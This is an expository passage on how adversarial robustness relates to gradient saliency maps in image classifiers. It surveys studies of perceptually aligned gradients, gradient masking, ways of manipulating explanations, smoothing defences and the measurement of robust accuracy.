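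Their theorem describes a limit in which the numbers of training images and hidden units go to infinity while the budget and the weight decay shrink to zero at matching rates. In one allowed schedule for n training images, both shrink like n^(−1/3). The trained networks then approach a classifier with the lowest achievable expected loss. Among all classifiers with that loss, it minimises

(average of ‖∇f(x)‖₁ over the images) + a · (complexity of f)

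where a is the limiting ratio of weight decay to budget. If several classifiers are equally accurate, in other words, ℓ∞ training picks one with a small gradient and low complexity.

The proof does not cover deep networks, and the budgets used in practice stay fixed instead of shrinking to zero. The objective also differs from that of standard adversarial training for most losses, although the two gave very similar results in the experiments. A small ℓ1 norm doesn't guarantee a sparse map, since the map could instead be faint everywhere. Penalties on the ℓ1 norm usually produce zeros, as in the two-pixel example, but the theorem concerns only the norm's size.

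Lunk and colleagues tested the prediction on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet. Larger ℓ∞ budgets gave gradients with a smaller ℓ1 norm and more entries below a fixed threshold, even when the budgets were too small to hurt accuracy. A faint map can have many entries below the threshold without being sparse, but they also computed the Hoyer sparsity, which depends on the ratio of the ℓ1 norm to the ℓ2 norm and not on overall brightness. Hoyer sparsity also rose with the ℓ∞ budget, but not with ℓ2 adversarial training or weight decay, which supports the idea that sparsity comes from the ℓ∞ norm in particular.

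### Clear gradients without adversarial training

Other ways of making a classifier robust also change its gradients. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, studied randomised smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and averages the results. Smoothing guarantees that the label stays the same within some ℓ2 distance of the image, but only with high probability because it relies on sampling.

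One experiment followed the gradient of a chosen class for many steps, rather than looking at single maps, and examined the resulting picture. The total change was limited to an ℓ2 length of 40, about a tenth of the pixel range per value if spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image. With an ordinary ImageNet network, the picture just became grainy. With a smoothed ResNet-50, it gained recognisable features of the chosen class, as it does with an adversarially trained network. When the smoothing noise had a standard deviation of 0.25, these features were scattered across the picture, while at 1.0 a single object tended to appear.

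Kaur and colleagues judged these pictures by eye, but their result still makes it unlikely that clear gradients are peculiar to adversarial training. At each step, they followed the average gradient over 20 noisy copies of the image, which is a SmoothGrad map. Such a map describes a smoothed classifier, and in this case that was the classifier they were attacking.

These effects are now usually called "perceptually aligned gradients." In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) point out that researchers use the term for maps that highlight relevant features, gradients that make an image look like a given class when followed for many steps, and the clean look of SmoothGrad maps. The paper offers one explanation for all three.

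Real photographs are a tiny fraction of all possible arrangements of pixel values. We can picture them as a thin curved surface in a space with one dimension per pixel value. Some small changes, such as turning a dog's head slightly, move along the surface to another plausible photograph, but most, including nearly all random noise, move off it. Srinivas and colleagues split the gradient into a part along the surface and a part perpendicular to it. They prove that, for very small noise, off-surface noise causes the same share of the classifier's squared response as the perpendicular part contributes to the gradient's squared length. If a classifier hardly reacts to off-surface changes, its gradient must therefore lie mostly along the surface, pointing towards other plausible photographs.

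Robust training should reduce the perpendicular part of the gradient first. Training photographs lie on the surface, so a network can stop responding to off-surface changes without losing accuracy on those photographs. Reducing its response along the surface lowers accuracy, because that response lets it tell a dog from a cat.

In ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, putting more weight on robustness at first reduced sensitivity to off-surface noise and left sensitivity along the surface about the same. With still more weight, sensitivity along the surface also fell, and accuracy dropped steeply. This happened with a gradient penalty, randomised smoothing and ℓ2 adversarial training.

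Srinivas and colleagues measured how natural a gradient looks by comparing it with the output of a diffusion model, an image generator that can compute how to change a picture to make it more typical of its class. The similarity rose with robustness, peaked at an intermediate level and then declined. Two networks on opposite sides of the peak can therefore have equally clear maps but very different robustness. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that the diffusion model is a stand-in for an ideal classifier, and that their argument about the order in which training removes sensitivity is not a proof.

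Some researchers now choose robust networks for their gradients. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026), for example, uses adversarially trained ImageNet networks to find meaningful changes to an image, and cites the off-surface explanation as a reason to use such networks.

### Sparser maps that people trust more

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, examined whether the maps of adversarially trained networks are also more stable. They measured sparsity with the Gini index, which is 0 if every pixel has the same value and approaches 1 if a single pixel has all of it. To measure stability, they compared how much the map and the logits change when the image changes slightly and the label stays the same. A lower score means a more stable map. These are their results for plain gradient maps on CIFAR-10:

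| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gini index | Change in map relative to logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.9% | 4.8% | 0.49 | 2.33 |
| Adversarially trained | 80.5% | 54.3% | 0.68 | 2.55 |
| Adversarially trained, with smoothing block | 80.8% | 53.9% | 0.67 | 2.54 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser but less stable relative to the logits, even though the maps changed less when the researchers added noise to the images. Both findings can hold because the stability score divides the change in the map by the change in the logits. If training halves the change in the map but cuts the change in the logits to a quarter, the score doubles. The worse score may therefore mostly reflect how little a robust network's logits change.

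To improve the score, Bhusal and colleagues added a smoothing block near the start of the network. It blurs each feature channel, recombines the blurred channels and adds the result to the original channels. The block is used in both training and deployment, so the plain gradient, unlike a SmoothGrad map, is the gradient of the deployed classifier.

The block hardly changed the stability score on CIFAR-10. It helped more on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, where adversarial training had raised the score from 11.03 to 13.12 and the block lowered it to 11.77. On Imagenette, adversarial training had raised the score from 2.74 to 2.88, and the block lowered it to 2.77.

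The researchers then showed maps to 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. The students rated maps of 20 images for each kind of network, without knowing which network a map came from. They rated how much they agreed with two statements on a scale from 1 to 5. For the statement that the map gave enough information to understand the decision, the average was 2.08 for the ordinary network, 2.99 for the adversarially trained one and 3.33 for the one with the smoothing block. For "I trust the model's classification", the averages were 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14, in the same order. In a direct comparison, 58% found the maps from the network with the smoothing block easiest to understand, 27% chose the adversarially trained network's and 15% the ordinary network's.

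These ratings measure how convincing the maps look, since nobody had to predict the network's mistakes or find its weak points. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the network that the students trusted least is about ten percentage points more accurate than the other two. It is also by far the easiest to attack, so the students' distrust would be justified if they had attacks in mind. But the smoothing block raised both ratings without making the CIFAR-10 network any more robust.

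### From a clear map to a robust classifier

So far the evidence has run from robustness to clear maps. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested the reverse by training networks to have clear gradients without showing them any perturbed images. They added a penalty to the ordinary loss at each training image:

λ Σ [1 − cos(∇zₖ(x), dₖ(x))]

The sum runs over all classes, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and dₖ is a direction that should make the image look more like class k. The cosine does not depend on the size of the gradient, so the penalty does not directly reward small gradients. Small gradients would make a network more robust for a different reason.

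They tried several choices of dₖ. The simplest points from the training image x to a fixed example image of class k. The most elaborate comes from a diffusion model. They then tested the networks with AutoAttack:

| Network and training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.5 | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary | 93.6% | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet-18, example images | 79.5% | 46.6% | 13.5% |
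| ResNet-18, diffusion model | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
| ResNet-18, ℓ∞ adversarial training | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |
| Vision transformer, ordinary | 80.5% | 0.9% | 0.01% |
| Vision transformer, example images | 78.1% | 15.5% | 0.2% |
| Vision transformer, diffusion model | 85.8% | 61.0% | 22.1% |
| Vision transformer, ℓ∞ adversarial training | 62.2% | 42.8% | 24.6% |

Gradient masking is a concern here because the penalty changes the gradients that most attacks follow. Using AutoAttack makes masking a less likely explanation for the measured robustness, since one of its four attacks doesn't use gradients. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack and tested it on more than 50 published classifiers. In all but two cases, it found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported,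 and for 13 classifiers the difference was more than ten percentage points.

The diffusion-model results are strong evidence that training for clear gradients can produce real robustness. A stronger penalty gave clearer gradients and higher robust accuracy. Adding the penalty to existing adversarial training methods raised robust accuracy by 0.9 to 5.3 percentage points.

Classifiers with clear gradients are not always robust. With example images as targets, the vision transformer stayed almost defenceless against ℓ∞ attacks. The ResNet-18 trained with the diffusion model kept only 1.9% robust accuracy when the ℓ∞ budget doubled to 16/255. Ganz and colleagues judged by eye whether gradients were clear, so an auditor can't use their results to determine how clear a map would have to be to indicate robustness.

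Sparsity isn't a reliable sign of robustness either, because the loss gradient in Mehouachi and Jabari's networks also became concentrated on fewer pixels when catastrophic overfitting destroyed their robustness.

The strongest counterexample is theoretical. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Srinivas and Fleuret that one can alter a standard classifier's gradients arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy. One simple way is to add the same function h(x) to every logit. This preserves the differences between logits, and therefore the probabilities, the labels and the effect of every attack. But it adds ∇h to the gradient of each logit, and ∇h can be any pattern that is the gradient of some function. A logit map can therefore be clear or speckled whether the classifier is fragile or robust.

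A shift of this kind might help to explain why the vision transformer was weak. When the target direction for each class is r − x, where r is an example image, every class's target contains the same −x. If r and x are orthogonal and have equal length, −x alone has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with r − x. A network could therefore satisfy much of the penalty by adding a function with gradient −x to all its logits, which would not make it more robust. Ganz and colleagues did not test whether this happened.

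*Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* argues that adversarially trained classifiers resist such manipulation because their training depends on their gradients. That argument does not cover logit maps, because attacks during training usually follow the gradient of the loss, and adding h to every logit does not change the loss at any image. Mapping the margin, which is the difference between two logits, avoids this particular problem because h cancels.

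## How saliency maps can hide a weakness or be manipulated

A classifier that is easy to attack can still have a blank or reassuring saliency map. There are three possible causes, and each needs a different check: the gradient may be unusable, someone may have altered the classifier to change its maps, or someone may have altered the image.

### Large logits can blank the map

Multiplying all of a network's logits by the same positive number never changes the predicted label, but it can make the loss gradient vanish. If there are only two classes, the loss gradient for the earlier two-pixel image, with margin m = 0.6 and margin gradient ∇m = (3, −4), is −p∇m, where p is the probability of the wrong class.

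| | Original logits | Logits multiplied by 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0.6 | 600 |
| Margin gradient | (3, −4) | (3000, −4000) |
| Probability of the wrong class | 0.35 | about 10⁻²⁶¹ |
| Loss gradient in 32-bit arithmetic | (−1.06, 1.42) | (0, 0) |
| ℓ2 distance to the boundary | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Every perturbation that fools the original classifier also fools the scaled one, but the scaled classifier's loss-gradient map is blank because the computer stores the probability as zero. Neural-network software commonly uses 32-bit numbers, which can't represent positive values below about 10⁻⁴⁵.

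The map goes wrong well before it goes blank. Croce and Hein write the gradient of the cross-entropy loss as

∇L = (p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ pₖ∇zₖ

where y is the correct class and the sum runs over the others. With two classes and 32-bit numbers, p_y rounds to exactly 1 once the margin passes about 17, so the first term disappears. The second term survives up to a margin of about 100. Between these two values, a map rescaled for display looks normal, but it shows the gradient of the rival's logit alone instead of the margin's.

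Croce and Hein demonstrated the problem on a published CIFAR-10 defence. They ran projected gradient descent with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, about 8/255, on the original network and on copies with all logits divided by 10, 100 or 1,000. In the original, almost every entry of the loss gradient was zero and the attack was ineffective. Dividing the logits made the attack work and gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness.

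The margin gradient gets larger instead of vanishing, and its map looks the same after rescaling. For attacks, Croce and Hein went further and designed a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits at all:

−(z_y − largest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

For logits of 5, 4.4 and 2, with the first class correct, this ratio is −0.6/3 = −0.2. Multiplying every logit by 1,000 or adding 100 to each doesn't change it. Across 43 networks trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks, the same improved version of projected gradient descent left an average robust accuracy of 54.00% using the cross-entropy loss, 49.46% using the margin and 48.53% using this ratio. The choice of output to differentiate therefore changed the measured robustness by more than five percentage points.

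### Defences that relied on unusable gradients

Gradient masking has other causes too. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. The papers proposing them had claimed or argued for robustness even against attackers with full access to the network. Seven relied on gradient masking, and new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly.

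Some of the defences included a step with no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 and 0.69 both become six ones followed by four zeros. A tiny change usually has no effect on the code, so the exact derivative is zero almost everywhere and a plain gradient map would be blank. But raising the value from 0.69 to 0.71 changes the seventh digit to a one, and that increase is well within a budget of 8/255.

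Other defences changed the image at random before classifying it, so each gradient applied to only one random change. Others passed the image through so many calculations that the gradient became vanishingly small or extremely large.

To attack the random defences, Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random draws. If the defence adds Gaussian noise, this is the SmoothGrad calculation. Because the deployed classifier adds that noise itself, the average gives the gradient of its expected output, which a single noise-free gradient would not.

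For the other defences, they ran the network unchanged but used a smooth approximation of the blocking step when computing gradients. These are some of the results:

| Defence | Accuracy under earlier attacks | Accuracy under the new attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Image transformations such as JPEG compression, ImageNet | over 60% for the strongest | 0% |
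| Random resizing and padding, ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which tries to remove perturbations, CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

Plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10 kept 47% accuracy under attack, and Athalye and colleagues could not disprove its designers' claims. Adding thermometer encoding appeared to raise this accuracy to 80% but made the network easier to attack. The encoding had weakened the attacks used in training, so the network never learned to resist strong ones.

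Athalye and colleagues did not draw saliency maps, but the failed attacks used the same kind of gradient that a plain map displays. A map would therefore have been just as poor a guide to the perturbations that eventually worked.

### Signs of gradient masking

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that an attack is failing because of the gradient rather than because the network is robust:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an attack with many steps.
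- Attacks that don't use the network's gradients succeed more often than attacks that do.
- Some images resist even an attack with no limit on the size of the perturbation.
- Random search finds successful perturbations where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger budget doesn't make the attack succeed more often.

The overfitted network that Teymourian and colleagues studied showed the last of these, since one-step attacks of 6/255 did less harm than those of 2/255.

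Athalye and colleagues warned that the list might not cover every case. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) report in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers began to treat it as a sufficient test anyway. Discussing defences that inject random noise, they argue that a network can show none of the five signs and still appear robust because of masking. A saliency map can therefore be untrustworthy even when the network shows none of the signs, though any one of them is a good reason to distrust the map.

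### Adding the same function to every logit

Adding the same function h to every logit, as mentioned earlier, can change each logit's map without changing any margin or prediction. The addition cancels inside softmax:

exp(zₖ + h) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ + h) = exp(h) exp(zₖ) / (exp(h) Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)) = pₖ

The loss gradient therefore stays the same too (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020, *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*).

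Suppose the margin gradient (3, −4) comes from two classes, A and B, and someone adds a function with gradient (−4, 11) to both logits:

| Gradient | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Logit A, original | 4 | −1 |
| Logit B, original | 1 | 3 |
| Logit A, altered | 0 | 10 |
| Logit B, altered | −3 | 14 |
| Margin of A over B, original and altered | 3 | −4 |

Brightening the second pixel is the fastest one-pixel way to make the classifier choose B. In the altered map of logit A, however, brightening that pixel seems to favour A, and the first pixel seems to have no effect.

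Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, made such a change to VGG19, a standard ImageNet network. They added the same multiple of the activity in the top-left corner of the last grid of features to every logit. Grad-CAM maps computed from the logits then highlighted the top-left corner of the photograph, whether the class was "soccer ball" or "maze". The network's output probabilities did not change, and neither did the maps computed from them.

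Testing only the predictions can't reveal this change, and further training wouldn't remove it, because the loss doesn't depend on the added quantity. Lerma and Lucas note that anyone who can modify a shared model could make such a change, and that something similar could conceivably arise by accident.

They recommend computing maps from the probabilities. This prevents the manipulation but brings back the problem of vanishing gradients, since the gradient of p_y is p_y Σ pₖ∇mₖ and every rival's probability can be close to zero. Of the four common choices, only the margin gradient avoids both problems:

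| Map | All logits multiplied by 1,000 | Same function added to all logits |
|---|---|---|
| Logit gradient | Same pattern | Pattern can change completely |
| Probability gradient | Can vanish | No change |
| Loss gradient | Can vanish | No change |
| Margin gradient | Same pattern | No change |

Some tests of saliency maps delete the highlighted pixels and measure how far a logit falls. Part of that fall may come from h, a term added equally to every logit, which doesn't affect the predicted probabilities. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore recommend measuring the change in probability or accuracy instead.

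### Networks trained to mislead

Using the margin doesn't protect against every change to a network. Srinivas and Fleuret also show that two networks can have similar losses but very different loss gradients. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) gives a geometric reason. If photographs form a thin surface within the space of all possible images, a function defined on that surface can be extended to the rest of the space with any derivatives perpendicular to the surface. Someone could therefore retrain a network to give the same answers on real photographs but produce quite different gradient maps, including margin maps.

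This kind of retraining can change the effect of an attack, whereas adding the same function to every logit cannot. The retrained network responds differently to changes that move an image off the surface, as most adversarial perturbations do. Its margin map is correct for infinitesimal changes to the image. But the new gradient may hold only over a tiny distance, like the gradient of the ripple in the one-pixel example, and then the map does not show the effect of perturbations as large as the attacker's budget allows.

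Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *DiffGradCAM*, tested whether differences between logits help against networks trained to mislead. They fine-tuned four ImageNet networks so that their maps would highlight the edges of every image instead of the object. Then they compared the maps of 5,000 images before and after fine-tuning, with each map rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They tried ordinary Grad-CAM and versions that subtract either the average of the other logits or the largest of them. The table gives the mean squared change, so lower values mean that the map was harder to manipulate:

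| Score used for the map | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | Inception v3 | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class logit (Grad-CAM) | 0.102 | 0.232 | 0.255 | 0.111 |
| Logit minus average rival | 0.046 | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.115 |
| Logit minus strongest rival | 0.120 | 0.091 | 0.124 | 0.086 |

Subtracting the average for the rival classes cut the change by more than half on three of the networks but didn't help on ConvNeXt. If fine-tuning had only added the same function to every logit, both difference maps would have stayed the same, so the network must have changed in other ways too. Subtraction also helped little with Grad-CAM++, a later variant that was already hard to manipulate on most of the networks.

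Piland and colleagues recommend the average as the default, partly because it gives almost the same maps as Grad-CAM on unaltered networks. This similarity is a drawback for finding weaknesses, because a map that barely differs from the class's logit map can't add much about which rival an attack could reach. The version with the strongest rival uses the margin that decides the label, but its maps changed more than the average's on three of the four networks, perhaps because fine-tuning sometimes changed which rival was strongest. The experiments don't include a network fine-tuned specifically to mislead the difference maps, which is what a manipulator who knew about the defence would try.

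### Images altered to move the map

Someone who can't change the network may still be able to manipulate the saliency map by changing the image. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, looked for perturbations that keep the label but move the bright area of the map. They tested SqueezeNet on 512 ImageNet photographs that it had labelled correctly, using perturbations with an ℓ∞ norm of up to 8/255. In one photograph of a truck, the bright area moved to a cloud above the truck, while the network still labelled the picture "trailer truck". Integrated gradients were harder to manipulate than plain gradients, but not immune.

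The comparison with random noise may matter more to someone who doesn't expect an attack. When Ghorbani and colleagues randomly moved every pixel value in an image up or down by 8/255, less than 30% of the saliency map's 1,000 brightest pixels stayed in that group. Two unrelated maps of a 224 by 224 image would share about 2% of their top 1,000 pixels, so the map kept some information, but a list of its top pixels was unreliable even without an adversary.

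In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019), Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues showed that the manipulator can choose the new map. They altered a photograph of a dog so that its map closely matched that of a cat photograph. In another example, the map spelled out a sentence saying that it had been manipulated. They tested 100 images on VGG-16 for each of six explanation methods. None of the predicted labels changed, and the network's outputs typically moved by only about 0.001. The manipulation also worked on three other networks and on CIFAR-10.

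In both studies, a plain gradient map still correctly describes the network at the altered image, a point Ghorbani and colleagues stress. The map measures the effect of infinitesimal changes, and these effects differ between the original and altered images. But a map of one image does not reliably describe the images around it, and anyone who uses a map to predict an attack of a given size assumes that it does.

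### Why curvature makes maps fragile

Changing the image by δ changes the gradient by approximately Hδ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the score. H is zero for a linear classifier, so no perturbation can change its saliency map, but if the score function is curved, a perturbation can change the map a lot while the score stays the same.

Consider a score that depends on two pixel values, a and b, as

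f = √(a² + b²)

At (0.1, 0), the score is 0.1 and the gradient is (1, 0), so the map highlights only the first pixel. At (0, 0.1), the score is still 0.1 but the gradient is (0, 1), so the map highlights only the second. The two images are only 0.14 apart, but the gradient turns by 90 degrees between them because it is always perpendicular to the circle of points with a score of 0.1, and that circle has a radius of only 0.1. On a circle of radius 10, moving the same distance would turn the gradient by less than one degree.

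Dombrowski and colleagues prove a general version. Once each gradient has been scaled to length 1, the difference between the gradients at two images with the same score is at most

λ · d

where d is the length of the shortest path between them along which the score stays constant, and λ is the largest curvature of the constant-score surface nearby. The path can be much longer than the straight line between the images, so two images that look identical may still have very different maps.

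Changing an image in the direction that most alters its saliency map doesn't necessarily change its predicted label. Ghorbani and colleagues compared the map-changing and label-changing directions for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and describe them as orthogonal. A network that resists attacks on its labels may therefore still have unstable saliency maps.

### How far smoothing helps

Dombrowski and colleagues reduced the curvature by replacing each ReLU with a rounded version, softplus, when computing the map. The classifier itself kept its ReLUs:

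softplus(x) = (1/β) log(1 + exp(βx))

A smaller β makes the bend gentler. As Dombrowski and colleagues lowered β, the map of the manipulated image returned to the original map, and increasing the noise in SmoothGrad had the same effect. They prove that, for a network with a single ReLU, the softplus gradient equals the average of ReLU gradients over noise from a particular distribution that closely resembles a Gaussian. In deeper networks the two methods produce only similar maps, but softplus needs one backward pass while SmoothGrad needs many. Someone who knows about the smoothing can still attack the smoothed map directly, although they found this substantially harder.

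Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, prove a limit on how fast a SmoothGrad map can change. If the score always lies between −F and F, moving the image by an ℓ2 distance d changes the map by at most

(2F / σ²) · d

A plain gradient map of a ReLU network has no such limit, because its gradient can jump when a ReLU switches on or off. But SmoothGrad's guarantee is weak for large images. If the score is a probability and σ is 0.1, the bound is 200d. The same assumptions limit the length of any SmoothGrad gradient to about 8, so two maps can't differ by more than about 16, and the bound is informative only when d is below 0.08. A change of that size, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image, alters each value by about a twentieth of one 8-bit step.

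The experiments are more encouraging than the bound. On 200 ImageNet photographs, Wang and colleagues used perturbations designed to disrupt the plain gradient map of a ResNet-50 and measured their effect on other maps. Averaging their results over budgets from 2/255 to 16/255 gives the approximate share of the 1,000 brightest pixels that stayed in the top 1,000:

| Map | Share of top pixels kept |
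|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 24% |
| Integrated gradients | 34% |
| SmoothGrad | 47% |
| Average over uniform instead of Gaussian noise | 51% |

The smoothed maps kept about twice as many of their top pixels as the plain map did, but they still lost about half, even though the attack did not target them. When the attacks targeted each map directly, the smoothed maps also did better on most measures, especially on ImageNet.

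Wang and colleagues also tried reducing the curvature of the network itself by penalising the largest eigenvalue of an approximate Hessian of the loss. On CIFAR-10, this made saliency maps about as stable as adversarial training did. However, the approximation, like the loss gradient, shrinks towards zero when the network becomes extremely confident, so a network could reduce the penalty by enlarging its logits without making its margin any less curved.

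Smoothing only the map makes it harder to manipulate but hides sharp changes that an attacker can use. A large difference between the plain and smoothed maps may be a sign of manipulation, but ordinary images can also produce one.

### Attacks without access to the network

Most of these manipulations require the network's weights, but *EXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) describes an attack that uses only the network's predictions and explanations. The attack takes the features that a map highlights in a picture of the runner-up class and blends them faintly into the original image in a single step. The paper compares this with adding random noise of matching strength. The table shows results for plain gradient maps when the attack blended in the top 10% of positive features. Two maps with equal totals and no bright pixels in common would differ by 200%.

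| Network | Change to the image | Change in the map | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Blended features, strength 0.09 | 68.3% | 3.9 points |
| ResNet-18 | Noise, strength 0.09 | 59.6% | 1.5 points |
| ResNet-18 | Noise, strength 0.15 | 68.5% | 2.7 points |
| ViT-B16, a vision transformer | Blended features, strength 0.09 | 93.4% | 2.9 points |
| ViT-B16 | Noise, strength 0.09 | 52.4% | 0.8 points |
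| ViT-B16 | Noise, strength 0.15 | 66.7% | 1.3 points |

On the vision transformer, the blended features clearly changed the saliency map more than noise of the same strength did. On ResNet-18 the difference was small, and somewhat stronger noise changed the map just as much with less effect on the network's confidence. The ResNet-18 result is therefore better evidence that plain gradient maps are unstable than that this attack is especially powerful. The measure also adds up changes at every pixel, so it doesn't distinguish a bright area moving to another object from a change in the pattern of speckle.

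Pesce and colleagues consider the low requirements a serious concern in fields such as medicine, where a doctor might act on the highlighted area. The same kind of change could also mislead a detector that relies on saliency maps.

### Measuring robustness directly

Measuring robustness directly avoids having to decide whether a saliency map is trustworthy. A successful attack proves that an image is vulnerable, but when an attack fails, a better one might still succeed. The share of images that survive a set of attacks is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. A certificate is a mathematical proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the label the classifier gives an image, so the share of images that are correctly labelled and certified is a lower bound.

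Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly. Attacks change the label of 300 of these, and certificates guarantee robustness for 350 others. The remaining 250 are undecided, so the true robust accuracy lies between 35% and 60%. Better attacks or tighter proofs can narrow this range.

Combining attacks matters because different attacks can succeed on different images. If a classifier labels every clean image correctly, and two attacks each succeed on 30% of the images with no overlap, its robust accuracy is at most 40%, although each attack alone would give 70%. Athalye and colleagues recommend counting an image as robust only if it survives every attack. AutoAttack applies this rule to its four attacks. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

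RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack as its standard test but also accepts results from attacks designed for a particular defence. According to the copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms, its goal is to report the tightest known upper bound on each model's robust accuracy. Results from these attacks are especially welcome when AutoAttack flags its own estimate as possibly too high.

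CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness* listed three RobustBench results in 2026 for CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The best was 71.1% accuracy under attack, for a 2023 network by Peng and colleagues, followed by 70.7% and 66.1%. The full leaderboard may include higher scores. The 71.1% result is far above the 46% that Mądry and colleagues reported in 2017, although the two results were measured with different attacks.

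Certified accuracy has tended to be lower. In 2020, Croce and Hein wrote that provable defences could not yet match adversarial training on datasets such as CIFAR-10 when the perturbations were large, and Wang and colleagues noted that such defences did not scale well to large networks. A low certified accuracy doesn't mean that attacks exist for the remaining images, because the proof method may be too weak to cover them. RobustBench accepts certified models but concentrates on measured robustness. The documentation on Ecosyste.ms says it is often unclear which defences really improve robustness and which only defeat particular attacks.
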